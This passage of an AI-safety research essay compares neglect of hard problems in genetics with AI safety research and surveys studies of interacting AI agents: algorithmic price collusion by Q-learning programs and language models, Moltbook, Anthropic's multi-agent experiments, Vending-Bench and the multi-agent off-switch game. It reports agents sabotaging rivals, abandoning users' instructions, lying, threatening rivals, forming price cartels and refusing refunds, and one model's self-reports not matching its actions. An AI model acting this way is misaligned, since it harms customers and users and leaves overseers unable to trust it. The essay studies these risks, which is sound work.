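Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in genetics. One of their examples is Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes extremely low HDL cholesterol. In 1982 scientists found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, which drew attention away from other candidates. They didn't identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited disorder of the colon, early research produced only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, eight years earlier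 than for Tangier disease, although the two diseases had received a similar number of papers.

The researchers compared 5,519 diseases using records from 1980 to 2019, grading each disease by the best genetic lead that scientists had found by 2000. Diseases with a middling lead were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads, and breakthroughs came 1.7 years later on average. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 16 points, but the results show a difference that large only for diseases that few scientists studied. In the years after a middling discovery, the number of new genes explored per paper fell by an amount equal to 24% of the average.

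This evidence is weaker than the experiment. A gene's grade depends partly on how many publications support its link to the disease, so a gene that few scientists study could hardly count as a breakthrough, whatever its biology. The data also provide little evidence about competition. The effect on breakthroughs was not significant for the diseases with the most scientists, but the estimates for those diseases are very imprecise. The estimated delay was nearly the same for the diseases with the most scientists (2.3 years) and the fewest (2.5 years).

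To get closer to cause and effect, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists tend to study genes with a mouse counterpart first, because experiments on them are cheaper. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be middling ones. This method gave much larger estimates, a fall of 60 points and a delay of 16 years. But its comparison group included diseases that had already had a breakthrough by 2000, so their size means little.

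### The art of the soluble

Working on easy problems can be good scientific judgement. The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble", and *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 1991) quotes his rule: "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." Medawar accepted that this left some of the most important problems in biology off the agenda for the time being. He also insisted that anyone who wants to make important discoveries must study important problems, as Chemistry World's *Why working on something that’s just ‘interesting’ is not enough* recalls. On this view, scientists should rule out the problems they can't solve and then choose among the rest by importance, not by how quickly they give results.

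Easy problems can also prepare researchers for hard ones. 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a physicist's blog post, compares scientists to someone who needs night-vision goggles to search a dark park. It makes sense to build the goggles under the streetlight. They may not work well in the dark at first, because they have been tested only in the light, but someone who has already built a pair can adjust them.

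Genetics offers some support for concentrating on what is easier to study. Stoeger and colleagues found that papers reporting new human genes were especially likely to cite research on other species. Mice, fruit flies and yeast are far easier to experiment on than people, and work on them led scientists to human genes.

Neglected genes also seem to be harder to study. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, compared the 500 most-studied genes with a sample of little-studied ones. The popular genes were typically about four times as active. The little-studied genes tended to be active in fewer tissues and to have evolved more recently, so they are less likely to have a useful counterpart in laboratory animals. Popular genes had also changed less during evolution, which is often a sign that an organism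 can't function without them. Genes that are easier to study are therefore somewhat more likely to be important, which justifies part of the extra attention they get.

Sensibly starting with easy problems and being biased toward them look the same at any one moment, because in both cases most people are working on easy problems. The difference appears when hard problems become easier, because researchers who were only waiting for better tools should then move to those problems. In the gene data, many did not. Of the genes that had never received a full paper, 83% already had some gene-specific data that could have helped researchers plan experiments, and 25% had at least three different kinds.

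Another sign of bias is that researchers pass over important genes they could already study. A gene called C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, and appeared unusually often in experiments on gene activity. Yet nobody had followed it up until shortly before Stoeger and colleagues wrote. Difficulty doesn't always keep researchers away from an important gene, either. They have studied TERT heavily because it helps control how cells multiply, even though its activity is undetectable in most adult tissues.

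It also matters whether the easy work helps with anything else. Hoelzemann and colleagues checked whether a middling gene for one disease often turned out to be a breakthrough for a related disease. This happened only slightly more often than with a weak gene, which is little benefit if the purpose was to learn something useful about other diseases. They also considered whether some diseases had no better gene to find. Even among diseases for which scientists had found a strong gene by 2019, the discovery took longer if the early lead was middling.

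The idea that scientists study the easiest genes first explains early gene research fairly well, when they depended on abundant proteins and laboratory animals. It explains much less after about 2000. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* points out that studying every gene equally would also be a mistake, because resources are limited. But attention could be much more even than it is in the current literature, which still favours the genes scientists knew in 1991.

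### How far the comparison carries to AI safety

The gene studies suggest revising the streetlight reply, because researchers kept working on the genes that used to be easiest to study even after others had become accessible. This could help explain why the topics of AI safety papers don't match the experts' ratings of tractability. But capable agents are recent and papers take time to appear, so the mismatch may be partly due to that delay.

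Nobody can repeat the comparison between attention and importance in AI safety, because the field has no equivalent of the genetic surveys that give a partly independent measure of importance. So the charge of streetlighting rests mostly on argument. *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments* makes the charge without data, objecting that questionnaires assume a language model can accurately report what it would do. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5's answers often didn't match its actions, which supports that objection. This is evidence that some convenient tests are poor, but not that researchers chose them because they were convenient.

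The game is a closer comparison in one respect. Safety researchers publish many of their findings, so others can benefit from a discovery without doing the search themselves, as in the version of the game where the ruby did most harm. A funder can pay people to explore. With gems worth 1, 6 and 11, a payment of slightly more than 1 would make exploring worthwhile for the player and still leave the group better off. However, the players knew what a diamond was worth and how likely they were to find one. Nobody knows whether the fall in Claude models' sandbox failures is a ruby or a diamond, or how much better the alternatives might be.

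Delays matter more when time is short. A middling lead added 1.7 years to the search for a disease gene. A delay that long would use up much of the time left if very capable AI arrives by 2030, which Google DeepMind's safety plan treats as possible. A short deadline favours work that produces safeguards now, but leaves less reason to expect researchers to use today's tools on harder problems later.

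Urgency alone may not change researchers' habits either. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* examined papers from early in the pandemic and found that researchers ignored genes that large-scale experiments had linked to the disease, unless those genes had been heavily studied before the pandemic. It was too soon to know how important the ignored genes were, or whether follow-up studies were under way.

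The other large difference is that genes stay the same. A gene that scientists neglected in 1990 was still there to study in 2020, and earlier findings about other genes still held. AI models change within months, so results about one model may not apply to its successor, and a neglected problem may have changed by the time anyone studies it. Methods are more likely to last than findings. For example, researchers could change single facts in the messages between several agents, as AISI and Anthropic did with transcripts of a single agent. If model-level work is preparing the way for system-level work, such methods should start to appear in research on groups of agents as the cost of running those groups falls.

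## Pricing algorithms: a multi-agent harm that could be measured

Collusion between pricing programs is a multi-agent risk that economists could study with tools they already had. Many airlines, online shops and petrol stations let software set their prices. In a traditional cartel, managers meet in secret and agree on what to charge. Sellers can also keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut, which economists call tacit collusion. We can use the case of pricing software to check all three parts of the fourth premise, that multi-agent risks lack experiments, measures and anyone able to act.

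### Why a seller may decline to undercut

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. Most customers prefer the cheaper product, some are loyal, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. The table uses the market simulated in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), with 100 potential customers per period. At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge.

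| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, $1.92 | $33.8 | $33.8 |
| Firm 1 undercuts at $1.66, firm 2 stays at $1.92 | $41.2 | $20.1 |

Undercutting once earns firm 1 an extra $7.4. But if firm 2 then drops to the competitive price and firm 1 has to follow, firm 1 earns $11.5 less in each period of the price war than it did before. One such period cancels the gain, unless the firm cares much more about today than tomorrow. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next period. If the price war never ended, undercutting would be unprofitable whenever

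7.4 < 11.5 × δ / (1 − δ)

which is true for any δ above about 0.39.

So a firm can do better by leaving its price alone, even though nobody has promised anything, as long as each firm follows a rule of cutting its price when another does. Keeping prices up this way gets harder with more sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version of the market with four firms and the same 100 customers. In that version, a firm that undercuts to $1.50 gains about $14, and a period at the competitive price costs it only $12.

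### Programs that learned to answer price cuts

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether simple programs would find such rules by themselves. Their programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimates, one for every price it could charge in every situation. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each period, the program updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

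new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The programs started by choosing prices at random, then increasingly picked the price with the highest estimate. They had no information about customers' demand, no instruction to collude, and no way to exchange messages.

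To measure the outcome, the researchers calculated how much of the possible extra profit the firms had captured:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0% under full competition and 100% under perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the combination the researchers examined most closely, it was 85%, which would mean a profit of about $32 per firm in the worked example. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

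High prices don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. So once learning had finished, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period. If both had been charging $1.78, for example, it dropped to about $1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%. After a small forced cut, both programs charged even less in the following period, which is consistent with punishment but not with a gradual drift back to the old price.

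Calvano and colleagues also tested programs for which collusion should not be profitable. When they lowered δ to 0.35, just below the threshold in the worked example, the gain fell to 16%. Programs that couldn't remember the previous prices also came close to the competitive outcome.

### Training time, and whether this is collusion

At typical settings the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take about eight years for a shop that changed its prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising well before learning is complete, and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. They tested the second idea by giving trained programs new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original time,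 but for the shop that could still mean almost ten months. The objection that learning is too slow therefore has some force against Q-learning in ordinary shops, but less in financial markets, where millions of trades can take place within days.

Researchers also dispute whether the result is true collusion. In Lee's summary of the debate, some have shown that programs can get stuck at high prices because they explore too little, and others that the outcome depends on the program's design, such as whether it works out what it would have earned at other prices. The forced price cut is good evidence of collusion for the programs that Calvano and colleagues built, but it doesn't show that other programs behave the same way. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other learning methods in every combination, in a market where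 the cheapest seller wins every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended at competitive prices.

Customers pay the same high price whether the pricing programs are colluding or just missing easy profits. The difference affects how long the harm lasts, because a company has a reason to replace a program that misses easy profits but not one that colludes successfully.

### German petrol stations

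A simulation can't show that real customers pay more. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for evidence in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce what software they use, so the researchers inferred it from their prices. They searched each station's records for structural breaks (sudden, lasting changes) in signs of automated pricing, such as how often the station changed its price. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method was detecting adoption of the software.

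Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and they might do so when local conditions are changing in ways that would affect their margins anyway. To address this, Assad and colleagues used adoption by the brand's headquarters, which makes a particular station more likely to get the software but has little to do with that station's local conditions.

Adopting the software raised margins, but where two stations competed locally, margins rose only after both had adopted it. In a working paper, Assad and colleagues (2021) also reported that adoption did not raise the margins of stations without a local competitor. If the software only predicted demand better, those stations and the lone adopters should have benefited too. The pattern therefore suggests that margins rose because the programs interacted, and Clark and Ershov, two of the paper's authors, conclude that adoption "may have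 softened competition".

The prices don't show how this happened. The programs may have learned to respond to price cuts, someone may have written that response into them, or both stations may have bought from a vendor that steered its customers towards higher prices. These possibilities would call for different remedies.

### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without months of trial and error, because it already has general knowledge about business from its training text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of each of the two firms in the market Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 periods, each copy received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise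 long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The copies could not communicate.

Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and the wording of the instructions affected how far. One version repeated the profit goal and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The other reminded the model that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales volume. The first version led to substantially higher prices than the second, and to profits close to those of a monopoly. The average price under the second was $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The reminder added no new information, because copies given the first version also said, in all 20 trials, that a lower price would sell more.

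To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound runs and replaced a copy's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. Fish and colleagues did this in autumn 2024, almost two years before AISI and Anthropic rewound the transcripts of Mythos 5. In this case, research on interacting agents did not depend on model-level work for its method.

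The researchers tried to reduce collusion by telling the model to prefer earlier profit to later profit, because economic theory predicts that sellers who care less about the future will collude less. The average price barely changed, and the model's notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. It earned an average of $27.2 per firm under the instructions that had led to the highest prices, a profit gain of about 43%.

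In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and prices averaged 12% to 32% above the competitive level. Lee's experiment used an inexpensive model from each of four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano. This is closer to a real market in one respect, because real competitors may buy models from different companies. Four sellers competed for 200 periods, and Lee ran each combination 20 times. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

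| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | $1.55 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 |

The GPT sellers charged the highest prices but had the lowest profit gain, because their prices had drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying. Anyone who looked only at the profit gain would mistake this for fierce competition, so even a well-established measure can be invalid when sellers behave in a way its designers didn't expect.

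Lee's results also suggest that Claude and Gemini sellers' prices stay high more because of inertia than because sellers punish undercutting. After the first 30 periods, these sellers answered a new undercut with a price cut only about one time in five. In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers undercut them slightly and took a larger share of the profit.

How a company sets up its model may matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler and colleagues found that language models could keep prices high when they chose a price every period and saw the full history, including their rivals' prices. When two copies of the same kind of model each received a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing plans every 25 periods, competition between them pushed prices down towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine more than the model and its prompt.

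### RealPage and the new state laws

The best-known legal case concerns RealPage, which sold software that recommended rents to many competing landlords. The US Justice Department sued in 2024, alleging that the software used the landlords' confidential data to align their rents. RealPage therefore linked the sellers directly, whereas the programs in the experiments could respond only to prices.

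The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. ProPublica reports that RealPage agreed to stop offering software that bases recommendations on competitors' confidential data, and to stop surveying landlords for such data. According to the law firm Reed Smith, RealPage must also redesign some features, accept a court-approved monitor and help the government in its case against landlords. The company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. A court approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The law firm Taft tells landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they can carry on mostly as before.

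Some state cases continue. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for residents, because private settlements had already dealt with those claims (Koenig, 2026, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

A New York law that took effect in December 2025 goes further than the settlement. It prohibits landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", even if the software uses only public data. On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing that provision. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects, and called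 the decision a "close call". The rest of the law remains in effect, including a ban on operating or licensing such software to help landlords avoid competing. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), the attorney general asked the judge in October to reconsider. RealPage opposed the request. New Jersey has passed a differently worded law that takes effect in July 2027.

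California's law has applied to all industries since 1 January 2026. It covers "common" pricing algorithms, which Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* describes as those that have at least two users and rely on competitors' data. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) explains that companies can now be liable for coercing others into adopting a recommended price, and that plaintiffs can more easily get a conspiracy case past its first stage. But an analysis on Mondaq points out that a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may not prohibit much that was previously legal.

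None of these measures clearly covers two sellers whose separate programs respond only to each other's public prices, as in the experiments. Competition law generally requires an agreement, and these sellers have none. The fourth premise is partly right here, because regulators can act when a vendor connects the sellers but have no comparable way to intervene when the sellers are connected only through the market.

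Calvano and colleagues suggest that an authority suspecting collusion could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of the industry, which it could never do with a human manager. Such tests would give regulators evidence, but enforcement would still require a law that made the behaviour illegal.

### What a test of one model would have shown

Testing a pricing program alone can show how well it finds a profitable price, but not whether it will collude, because collusion requires more than one seller. Fish and colleagues ran this kind of test to choose a model for their experiment. Of five models, only GPT-4 found the best price for a monopolist, and it did so in all three runs. A company might well have chosen it for the same reason. The test was accurate, but it couldn't reveal the harm that two competing copies would do to customers. ChatGPT also answered no when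 the researchers asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

A developer could learn more by running several copies of its own model in a simulated market. This is already research on interaction, but it doesn't need help from competitors, and it would have revealed the high prices in Lee's Claude and Gemini markets. It would have been less useful for predicting mixed markets. The four single-model markets had an average profit gain of 40%, compared with 2% when each seller used a different model. But two Gemini and two Claude sellers did better together than either model did with its own copies. These comparisons are uncertain, because none of the seven differences between mixed and single-model markets remains statistically significant once Lee corrects for having tested several.

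### Whether changing one model would be enough

In a market with two sellers, changing one seller's algorithm may help a lot. German petrol stations did not raise their margins when only one of two local rivals had the software. When Fish and colleagues gave two firms different instructions, the seller with the more collusive instructions charged less than it did against a copy of itself, although both firms still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the more competitive instructions earned more than its rival. So the first company to make its pricing model more competitive may gain from it, unlike the first developer to fix a restaurant assistant.

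With more sellers, the effect depends on which models the other sellers use. Replacing two of Lee's four Claude sellers with GPT lowered the average price from $1.91 to $1.55, while replacing them with Gemini raised it to $2.08.

A developer could also change every copy of its model at once. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered GPT-5-mini's prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, which is below the competitive price and barely above cost. Sellers would earn almost nothing at those prices, so they would have a strong reason to delete the instruction or switch to another model. The instruction also may not always work. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. A change to one model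 can therefore be part of the remedy, but someone has to ensure that competing sellers keep it.

### Why prices were easier to study than most harms

For this harm, the first two parts of the fourth premise are wrong. Researchers have run controlled experiments, reused the same simulated market for six years, and compared their results on a common scale. The laboratory work has a fast feedback loop because an experimenter can change a sentence in a prompt and measure the effect on prices.

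But pricing is easier to measure than many system-level risks. Sellers record their prices, and petrol stations have similar enough costs to be compared with each other. Economists also already had a theory of competition, so they could calculate what prices would have been under competition. If AI gradually weakened a country's political institutions, researchers would have no single number to track and no agreed threshold for healthy institutions. Other risks are hard to study because the events are rare, even when the records are good. Banks know how much their customers withdraw each day, for instance, but there have been too few bank runs to show much about what savings assistants would do in one.

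Evidence from real markets also takes much longer to collect than evidence from simulations. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017, and the journal article on its effects came out in 2024.

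## Test environments for large populations of agents

Pricing was unusually easy to study. Researchers studying other risks from interacting agents usually have to build the experiment first. In June 2026 five organisations offered up to $10 million to people who would build such experiments. A few companies and academics had already started, with mixed results.

### What the funders want built

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the fund on 11 June. The company's partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder; the Cooperative AI Foundation; and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a project can receive either up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million, over one or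 two years. At $1 million each, the $10 million fund could pay for ten projects. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to choose the recipients in the autumn.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the research agenda and describes empirical work as "bottlenecked by the need for realistic and reproducible testbeds". That is close to the fourth premise, but the funders see the shortage of experiments as a reason to spend money on this area. They have five requirements for a testbed:

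- **Scalable:** it can hold a realistic number of agents, with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge.
- **High-fidelity:** it captures how the most advanced agents behave, instead of replacing them with a crude abstraction.
- **Externally valid:** researchers can say under which real conditions they should trust its results, and under which they should not.
- **Safe and secure:** researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without letting it out.
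- **Reproducible:** other researchers can use it to compare methods.

These requirements conflict. Advanced models are expensive to run, so a larger population usually means weaker agents. The funders invite research on whether small models trained to imitate advanced ones could stand in for them. Realism also conflicts with safety, as AISI's July incident showed. External validity may be the hardest requirement to meet, because it requires comparing the testbed with real groups of agents, and there are few to observe so far.

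The funders will not pay for work on the alignment, interpretability or robustness of single agents, remedies that rely on one operator controlling every agent, or research on how AI might concentrate power. They also exclude "toy systems", such as repeated matrix games and simple auctions, unless the applicants have a credible way to extend the results to agents that use language, tools and memory. The Q-learning experiments of Calvano and colleagues would probably fail that test, although they are among the most productive in the field. The call can therefore show whether $10 million brings the measurable progress on multi-agent risks that the surveyed experts expected, but it will reveal little about AI's effects on institutions.

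### Moltbook, a large population that nobody controlled

The largest group of agents that researchers have studied is on Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, which was not set up as an experiment. It opened on 28 January 2026, and only AI agents are supposed to post there, while their owners watch. Within days it had 1.5 million agents by its own count, whereas a well-known experiment at Stanford in 2023 had 25. Some of the Moltbook agents founded a religion, and others published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete.

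The site resembles human communities in some respects. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that a few posts receive most of the engagement, and that attention to a post declines roughly in inverse proportion to its age, so a ten-hour-old post gets about a tenth of the attention it got after one hour. Researchers could measure these population-wide patterns without looking inside any agent, but the patterns provide little information about safety.

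*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) is closer to a safety study. It examined posts urging other agents to act, which make up 18.4% of all posts according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). Risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that tried to enforce a norm, which suggests that agents may restrain one another without a moderator. However, the study used only the text of posts and replies, with no records of what the agents then did with their tools, so it cannot show whether any agent carried out a risky instruction or whether an objection ever stopped one from doing so.

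It is also unclear who wrote the posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society of more than two million registered agents with no human users in the loop. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that humans were absent. Security researchers found the site's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents. Journalists found that people could post directly under any agent's name.

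Li tried to separate the two kinds of activity by their timing. Most agents on the site use a program called OpenClaw, which wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone therefore posts at fairly regular intervals, and an owner who tells it to post immediately breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap)

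Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation of about 0.1, while gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours give about 1.4. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as probably autonomous and those above 1 as probably prompted by people. Of the 7,807 accounts with enough posts to classify, 26.5% looked autonomous and 36.8% looked human-prompted, with the rest in between. Li also traced six viral episodes to the accounts that started them. Three had irregular timing, one was mixed and two had posted too rarely to classify, so none was clearly autonomous.

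An accidental outage provided a check on the method. The site went offline for about 44 hours, and afterwards owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were actively running those accounts. But the outage also left a gap of at least 44 hours in the record of any account that posted before and after it, which would make the account's timing look irregular unless the analysis excluded that gap. Regular timing also doesn't prove that an agent acts independently, because an agent can follow its owner's script on schedule.

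Moltbook may not have contained much interaction to study either. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the site is mostly a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online. Moltbook clearly meets only one of the funders' five requirements, scale. Nobody can rerun it with one thing changed, and it was so insecure that strangers could take over its agents.

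### Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) uses smaller experiments that are easier to control. In one, three copies of the same model shared a computer, and each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

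Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted and agreed to a truce. They often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

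Mythos 5 did far worse than other Claude models in Anthropic's simulated cyber exercise, so single-agent tests gave no reason to expect such a good result. The result looks better than it is, though, because in some runs a copy of Mythos 5 made peace only after winning by force.

A truce isn't always what the users would want. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for scoring methods that would seem neutral but favour its own language. Anthropic's category of "truce" includes both these private settlements and the runs in which agents stopped and asked a person. A developer who trained models to raise the truce rate might get more of either outcome.

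#### Swarms and single agents at equal cost

A second experiment tested whether cooperation makes agents better at finding security flaws in software, a potentially dangerous capability. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects. For comparison, it assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code. The model was Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5.

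The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Since the group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, we can scale its result down to the same cost:

266 × (6.5 / 27) ≈ 64

The group seems to be three times as productive partly because Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core of each project, while about half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. Counting only flaws in the core, the group found about 32 for every 21 that the independent agents found, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis. The methods were also complementary, since only 12 flaws were found by both.

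This result supports the case for model-level work, because testing one agent and multiplying by the budget would have given a decent estimate of what the group could do. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, expects coordination to matter more in real attacks. Many agents in parallel can do more before the defenders respond, and one agent can suggest an idea that another would not have thought of.

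#### When the group does worse

For other tasks, multiplying would give the wrong answer. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent showed which was right. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. The agents either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't press it once the others had agreed.

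Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to share a computer system with limited capacity, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is the same problem as in the restaurant example, but here researchers can repeat the experiment. Anthropic expects real agents to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different developers. All of these groups consisted of Claude models, so the experiments don't yet show how agents from different companies would interact.

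### Vending-Bench Arena and a change in training

Vending-Bench Arena mixes models from different companies. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built it as a competitive version of an earlier test in which one agent runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. Futurism reports that each agent in the Arena has its own machine at the same location. The agents run their businesses for a simulated year and can email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

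Several Claude models behaved badly there, lying, forming cartels, threatening rivals and refusing to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to two parts of their training, one on business tasks and one meant to make them resistant to hostile agents. Anthropic left both parts out when it trained Opus 4.8, and Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared.

Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. The company found no cases of the deception it had seen in those models. Opus 4.8 also performed worse at the task.

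Here Anthropic had deliberately removed a suspected cause of the harm, whereas it had no such explanation for most of the improvement in its sandbox tests. It measured a harm between agents, changed the training and saw the harm fall in the next model. This is a feedback loop for a multi-agent risk, and the developer can act on it by changing the models it deploys. It isn't a controlled experiment, because a new model usually differs from the last in many ways. A proper test would compare two copies of one model that differed only in those two parts of the training. Some of the bad behaviour, such as lying to a supplier, would also have been visible without the Arena because it doesn't require a competitor, although forming a cartel does.

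Removing the training didn't resolve the problem, because developers have good reasons to want a model that hostile agents can't exploit. Anderson worries that training models to resist exploitation makes them exploit others, and perhaps makes them harder to correct. Later Claude models again behaved worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiating tactics returned in Claude Fable 5, which was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

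Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in a vending test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. These results are hard to combine into a single measure of safety. Breaking a promise is bad conduct, but customers benefit when a seller breaks a promise to keep prices high, so a test that rewarded agents for keeping their agreements would also reward price-fixing.

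Few developers publish tests of this kind. In August, Anderson found that the Arena was the only multi-agent test in companies' system cards, apart from some basic ones Anthropic included for Opus 5.

### Why correctable agents can form an uncorrectable group

Experiments can show that groups sometimes behave worse than their members. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that this can happen even when every member is corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off.

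Their model starts with a single agent that is considering an action. It can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. The action has some value *u* to the human, which is negative if the action is harmful. The agent doesn't know *u*, but believes that it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human knows *u* but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

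e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1)

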